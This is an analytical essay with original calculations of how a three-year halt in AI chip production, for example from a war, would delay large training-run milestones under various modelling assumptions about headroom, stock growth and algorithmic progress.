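If a model freezes the largest training run along with the world's stock of chips, a three-year halt in chip production delays a run of any given size by three years. If the leading company can gather existing chips, a run due within about nine months of the start of the halt still happens on time, but one due two years into the halt is probably two to three years late. If the US government gathers the chips instead, the run due two years into the halt is one to three years late, most likely a little over two.

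No published forecast compares these choices, so the delays below are original calculations. They start with the simplest kind of milestone, a training run of a fixed size, and then account for better algorithms.

### A run 625 times larger

Suppose a war stops all AI chip production on 1 January 2027, and some capability needs a training run 625 times the size of the largest one at that date. Without the war, the largest run would grow at its usual rate of fivefold a year and reach that size in four years (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625), so the capability would arrive at the start of 2031.

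The stock of chips triples every year until the war, stays the same for three years, and then goes back to tripling. The best-placed developer has a headroom of 30, meaning it could make its run 30 times larger on existing chips. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple, and 30 is probably too high.

The formulas use logarithmic growth rates:

g = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 (growth of the largest run)

h = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 (growth of the stock)

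L = 3 years (length of the halt)

H = 30 (headroom)

T = 4 years (time to the milestone without a war)

The number of years an increase takes is the natural logarithm of the multiple divided by the continuous growth rate, g. At fivefold growth per year, g = ln 5, so a 625-fold increase takes ln 625 ÷ g = 4 years.

### Four ways to treat the largest run

The simplest treatment is a frozen run, which stops growing when the stock does and returns to fivefold growth three years later. Every milestone after the start of the war slips by the length of the halt:

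delay = L = 3.0 years

A modeller might instead notice that the run normally grows faster than the stock, so its share of the world's chips rises by 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7-fold, every year. In the rising-share treatment, the stock stops growing but the share keeps rising at its old rate. By the end of the halt the run is behind schedule by three years of lost stock growth, a factor of 27. At fivefold growth, 27-fold takes two years:

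delay = L × h ÷ g = 2.0 years

A third modeller might simply guess that a chip shortage would slow the run's growth, say to a doubling each year. With s = ln 2 as the slower rate:

delay = L × (1 − s ÷ g) = 1.7 years

Under the capped-trend treatment, the run keeps growing fivefold a year until the developer has used up the headroom. After that, the run can grow only as fast as the stock. The delay is 1.8 years.

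| Year | Stock | Frozen run | Rising share | Slower trend | Capped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 8 | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 23 | 40 | 90 |
| 5 | 9 | 25 | 116 | 200 | 270 |
| 6 | 27 | 125 | 579 | 1,000 | 810 |
| 7 | 81 | 625 | 2,894 | 5,000 | 2,430 |
| Date the run reaches 625 | | Year 7.0 | Year 6.0 | Year 5.7 | Year 5.8 |

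The slower trend reaches 625 slightly before the capped trend, even though the capped trend is the fastest growth the chips allow. This happens because the slower trend exceeds the chip limit. When it reaches 625, the run needs 32 times its original share of the world's chips, but the developer can get only 30 times that share. Neither the formula for a slower trend nor the one for a rising share includes the limit on available chips.

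### How the capped trend works

The run grows fivefold a year until it is 30 times its original size, which takes

ln H ÷ g = 3.40 ÷ 1.61 = 2.1 years

A milestone due before then arrives on time. For a larger run, the developer has to wait until the factories reopen in year 3. From then on, the run grows from 30 times its original size at the same rate as the stock:

arrival = L + (gT − ln H) ÷ h

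delay = arrival − T

After the factories reopen, the remaining growth needed for the run of 625 takes (6.44 − 3.40) ÷ 1.10 = 2.8 years, so the run happens in year 5.8 instead of year 4.

The delay depends on when the milestone was due. A run due in 2.1 years isn't late, but one due a few weeks later has to wait for the factories and is almost 11 months late. The delay is 1.3 years for a milestone due in three years, 1.8 years for one due in four, and 2.7 years for one due in six. To keep growing fivefold a year through the whole halt, the developer would need a headroom of 125.

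The delay keeps lengthening after the factories reopen because the developer has already used its spare chips. Without a war, the largest training run would still be growing fivefold a year in years 4 to 6, partly because the developer would be taking a larger share of the world's chips. After a war, the developer already has the largest share it can get, so the run only triples each year.

The peacetime run reaches the same limit eventually:

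ln H ÷ (g − h) = 3.40 ÷ 0.51 = 6.7 years

From that point both runs grow with the stock and stay exactly three years apart. The war leads the developer to use its existing headroom earlier than it otherwise would have, but doesn't add any. Gathering chips therefore keeps near milestones on schedule but doesn't shorten the delay to distant ones.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also finds that harder milestones are delayed longer, but it models a permanent slowdown, so its delays have no upper limit. The delays here can grow only to the length of the halt.

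### The same run with measured inputs

A smaller headroom makes the delay much longer. With a headroom of 3, a milestone due in two years goes from being on time to 2.9 years late. With a headroom of 8, it is 2.0 years late.

The figure of 30 applies to a leading company only if no training run has yet been larger than Grok 4's. On the earlier estimates, a trend-sized run used 3 or 4% of the world's running chips in late 2026. After a shock, a company could put the equivalent of 12% into one run, and the US government perhaps 25%. The headroom is therefore about 3.5 times for a company and 7 times for the government.

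The stock also grew slightly less than threefold in the latest year, by a factor of about 2.6. Its average annual growth since 2022 was 3.3-fold, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

With 2.6-fold growth in the stock, a starting share of 3.5% and the smaller headrooms, the results for the 625-fold run are:

| Treatment | Delay with round inputs (years) | Delay with measured inputs (years) | Share of the world's running chips the run needs on arrival |
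|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen run | 3.0 | 3.0 | 48% |
| Rising share | 2.0 | 1.8 | about 150% |
| Slower trend | 1.7 | 1.7 | about 160% |
| Capped trend, leading company | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12% |
| Capped trend, US government | | 3.0 | 25% |

The rising share and the slower trend still give short delays, but only by using more chips than exist. (The last column assumes that training takes 100 days. An 11-month run would need about a third as many chips, which is still far more than a company could get.)

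Even the frozen run needs 48% of the world's chips when it arrives. The peacetime run would need the same share in 2031, so the original date was too early. If a company can use at most 12%, the 625-fold run arrives after 5.4 years without a war and 8.4 years with one. A modeller who applied the limit only to the war scenario would compare 8.4 years with the original 4 and report a delay of 4.4 years, but 1.4 years of that would have happened without a war.

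For nearer milestones, gathering chips helps more:

| Milestone due after | Delay, leading company | Delay, US government |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | none |
| 1 year | 2.4 years | none |
| 1.5 years | 2.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |

The company's headroom lasts a little over nine months and the government's about 14 months. That is close to the one-year gain that Berg and Ho expected from pooling American compute, and it prevents delay only for milestones that were already due soon. The AI Futures Project's latest median dates for an Automated Coder fall 1.5 and 3.5 years after the start of this halt.

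### How the peacetime forecast changes the delay

The table above assumes that the largest run would have reached the same share of the world's chips without a war, only later. That may be wrong in either direction. For a distant milestone, when the run has reached its largest possible share in both cases, the general formula is

delay = L − ln(largest share after a shock ÷ largest share without one) ÷ h

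If a war led to a government project that would never have happened otherwise, the share might be 25% instead of 12%. The delay would then be 2.2 years even for distant milestones, so consolidation would bring a lasting gain.

The largest training run could also shrink by more than global compute. In peacetime, a company can build matching sites for one big run, and might reach the 26% of the world's AI chips in Epoch AI's 2024 study. If the same company could use only 12% after a shock, because it had to use scattered clusters, the delay would be 3.8 years, longer than the halt itself. The gap would probably narrow once the factories reopened and the company could build matching sites again.

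The delay also depends on how quickly the largest run's share of the stock would have risen. Once training runs stop getting longer, the largest run would grow only about 2.9-fold a year, not much faster than the stock. A developer would then use little of its headroom without a shock, so the chips it gathered after one would mostly be chips it would not otherwise have used. A milestone due in two years would be 1.9 years late if a company gathered the chips and 1.2 years late if the government did.

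Epoch AI notes that developers could respond by adding chips faster, which would restore the fivefold trend and the longer delays. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, in which training's share of the world's chips soon stops rising, supports the slower case. The modest number of GPUs that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining also supports it. The two cases seem about equally likely, which puts a company's delay to a two-year milestone between 1.9 and 3.0 years.

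If the run's share wouldn't have risen at all, the saving from gathering chips would be permanent:

delay = L − ln H ÷ h

This gives a minimum delay of 1.7 years for a company and 1.0 years for the government, based on the measured headrooms. Both figures are for a run too large for existing chips, if production stops completely for three years and then restarts at full speed.

### A partial loss of production

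Production might not stop completely. If the stock keeps growing during the shock, the frozen-run formula becomes

delay = L − ln(stock at the end ÷ stock at the start) ÷ h

If factories outside Taiwan kept making AI chips at 40% of 2026 global sales, or about 13 million H100e a year, the delay would be 2.3 years. That share is roughly what would remain if AI chips depended on Taiwan only as much as other cutting-edge logic does. The running stock would rise from 42 million H100e to about 81 million in three years, including chips awaiting installation and excluding those that fail. If those factories also kept expanding at the old pace, the delay would be 0.9 years.

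A 90% loss of production better reflects how much AI chips depend on Taiwan. If the remaining 10% stays flat, the delay is 2.8 years, so treating the stock as frozen is a fair approximation. If the installed stock instead grows from 42 million to 47 million H100e, as in the earlier estimate, the delay is 2.9 years.

Partial production helps near milestones most. If the stock of chips is frozen, a company with a headroom of 3.5 can't do a run five times larger, so a run of that size due in one year has to wait for the factories to recover. If 40% of production continues and chips already sold are still delivered, the stock would grow by about half in the first year. The limit would rise to more than five times the original run, and the milestone could arrive roughly on time. The stock grows even when production is flat. Epoch AI notes that in peacetime, too, constant spending on chips would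 enlarge the stock for years.

### A slow restart

The formulas assume that growth returns to normal on the day the halt ends. That is plausible after a blockade that leaves factories idle but intact. After a shooting war, the industry would probably restart at a lower level, and the extra delay for a distant milestone would be roughly

ln(old output ÷ output at restart) ÷ growth rate of production

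If chip production grows 2.5-fold a year, restarting at half the old output adds about nine months to the delay, and restarting at a quarter adds a year and a half. For a milestone due in two years, the added delay is a month or two shorter, because the surviving chips still make up much of the stock when the milestone is reached.

Recovery could be faster if engineers kept improving chip designs during the halt, because each factory line might then produce more computing power when it reopened. Buyers would also have several years of unspent budgets, which could speed it up further. But Epoch AI finds that developers typically stop using a chip design for their largest models about 3.9 years after its release. Nvidia's first Blackwell chips date from 2024, so by 2030 labs would be doing their biggest runs on chips they would normally have moved to other work.

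### Slow consolidation

A company would need about a year to gather its chips and a government perhaps two. Suppose the usable headroom opens steadily over that time, so that the run can grow by the same multiple each month. A milestone within the headroom then arrives after

time to gather × gT ÷ ln H

The government's training run would grow 2.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, so a milestone due in one year would be about eight months late. If the government could consolidate compute instantly, the milestone would be on time. A company would consolidate compute faster but have less of it to consolidate, and a milestone due in six months would slip by less than two months.

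A training run too large for existing chips has to wait for the factories to reopen. A slow start in gathering chips therefore doesn't delay it further, as long as the developer finishes gathering them before the factories reopen.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time for a milestone due in two years under the capped trend. The baseline is a three-year halt, fivefold growth in the largest run, 2.6-fold growth in the stock, and headroom of 3.5 for a company and 7 for the government.

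| Change | Delay, leading company (years) | Delay, US government (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Largest run grows 4-fold a year | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Largest run grows 6-fold a year | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Largest run grows 2.9-fold a year | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Halt lasts 1 year | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Halt lasts 5 years | 5.0 | 4.3 |
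| Factories elsewhere keep making 40% of 2026 output | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Production restarts at half its old level | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Runs can last 11 months instead of 100 days | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| No run has been larger than Grok 4's | none | none |

The length of the production halt has the most predictable effect on the delay. Once a milestone cannot be reached until the factories reopen, each extra year of closure delays it by another year. Published estimates of the halt range up to 15 years, so the choice of estimate affects the delay far more than any choice about how to treat the largest run.

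The last row assumes that Grok 4's 2025 run is still the largest. In that case, a company has a headroom of 30 to 40, so a run 25 times larger fits on existing chips. That assumption is unlikely to be true, but knowing the size of the largest 2026 run would narrow the range of delays more than better data on the world's chip stock, which analysts already know fairly well.

The row for 11-month runs slightly understates the delay, because an 11-month run finishes almost eight months later than a 100-day run that starts on the same date. At the usual fivefold growth a year, the extra size equals about nine months of growth, so in normal times a developer would gain almost nothing by training for longer. It gains much more when the alternative is to wait for factories to reopen. The extra training time is also smaller if the largest runs already last seven or eight months, as the trend suggests.

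Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than raw arithmetic in the latest year. The index behind that figure also counts memory and communication between chips, which newer designs have improved. It may be the better measure of the stock if reinforcement learning makes up most of a large run. With this measure, which the table doesn't include, the limit would rise faster once production resumed, and the delays would be 2.3 and 1.8 years. But one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend.

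### Using research compute instead

The capped-trend formula also works for a developer's total research compute, with different inputs. If OpenAI still splits its chips evenly between research and serving users, its research uses about 8% of the world's running chips. A government with half the world's chips could devote about six times as many to research as OpenAI does. Experiments can run on separate clusters, so this figure doesn't need to be reduced for chips that can't work together.

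A company with 20% of the world's chips could reach only 2.4 times OpenAI's current research compute, even if it used all of them for research. If it kept half to serve users, it would reach 1.2 times.

Fourfold growth a year is a reasonable estimate for research compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and each dollar buys more compute every year. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute will grow about 3.5-fold because chips are becoming more efficient.

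With fourfold growth, a level of research compute due in two years would arrive 2.0 years late under the government and 3.0 years late under a company. The company's delay is the same as if research compute were frozen along with the stock. A lab already uses much more of its compute for research than for its largest run, so it has less room to expand research compute.

### Adding better algorithms

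Better algorithms shrink the run that a capability takes. With them included, effective compute normally grows 17.5-fold a year, and the lag behind this trend at the end of the halt is

lag = L − ln(growth in the run × improvement in algorithms) ÷ ln 17.5

The table uses the earlier figures for three years of algorithmic progress, 43-fold at the old pace and 4.8-fold if experiment compute stays flat.

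| Size of the largest run after three years | Lag if algorithms keep their old pace (years) | Lag if experiment compute stays flat (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 times as large (company) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 times as large (US government) | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Consolidating chips shortens the delay by about five months for a company in either column and about eight months for the government. Keeping algorithmic progress at its old pace shortens it by a little over nine months. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on what happens to research during a shock as on the size of the largest run.

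The time saved by gathering chips also shrinks later if the developer would have taken a larger share of the world's chips in peacetime anyway.

A modeller who wants to put such a path into Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model has to adjust its main equation, because experiments and training runs would no longer grow at the same rate. An appendix gives the correction:

correction = (experiments' share of R&D compute − λ/β × run's share) × (growth of the run − growth of experiments)

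Here λ/β is the long-run effect of experiment compute on algorithms, about 0.95 at OpenAI. The researchers expect the correction to be small in normal times, but after a supply shock it could account for most of the growth in effective compute. If a lab starts with 10% of its R&D compute in the final run and enlarges that run fivefold a year with outside chips while its experiment compute stays flat, the correction at first accounts for about 80% of the growth. Total R&D compute barely rises, so a forecast that used only the total would miss most of the gain.

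The researchers also offer an online calculator that forecasts time horizons from a path of future compute, entered in either FLOP or dollars. For a supply shock, the path should be in FLOP, because the dollar option assumes that computing power per dollar will keep improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.
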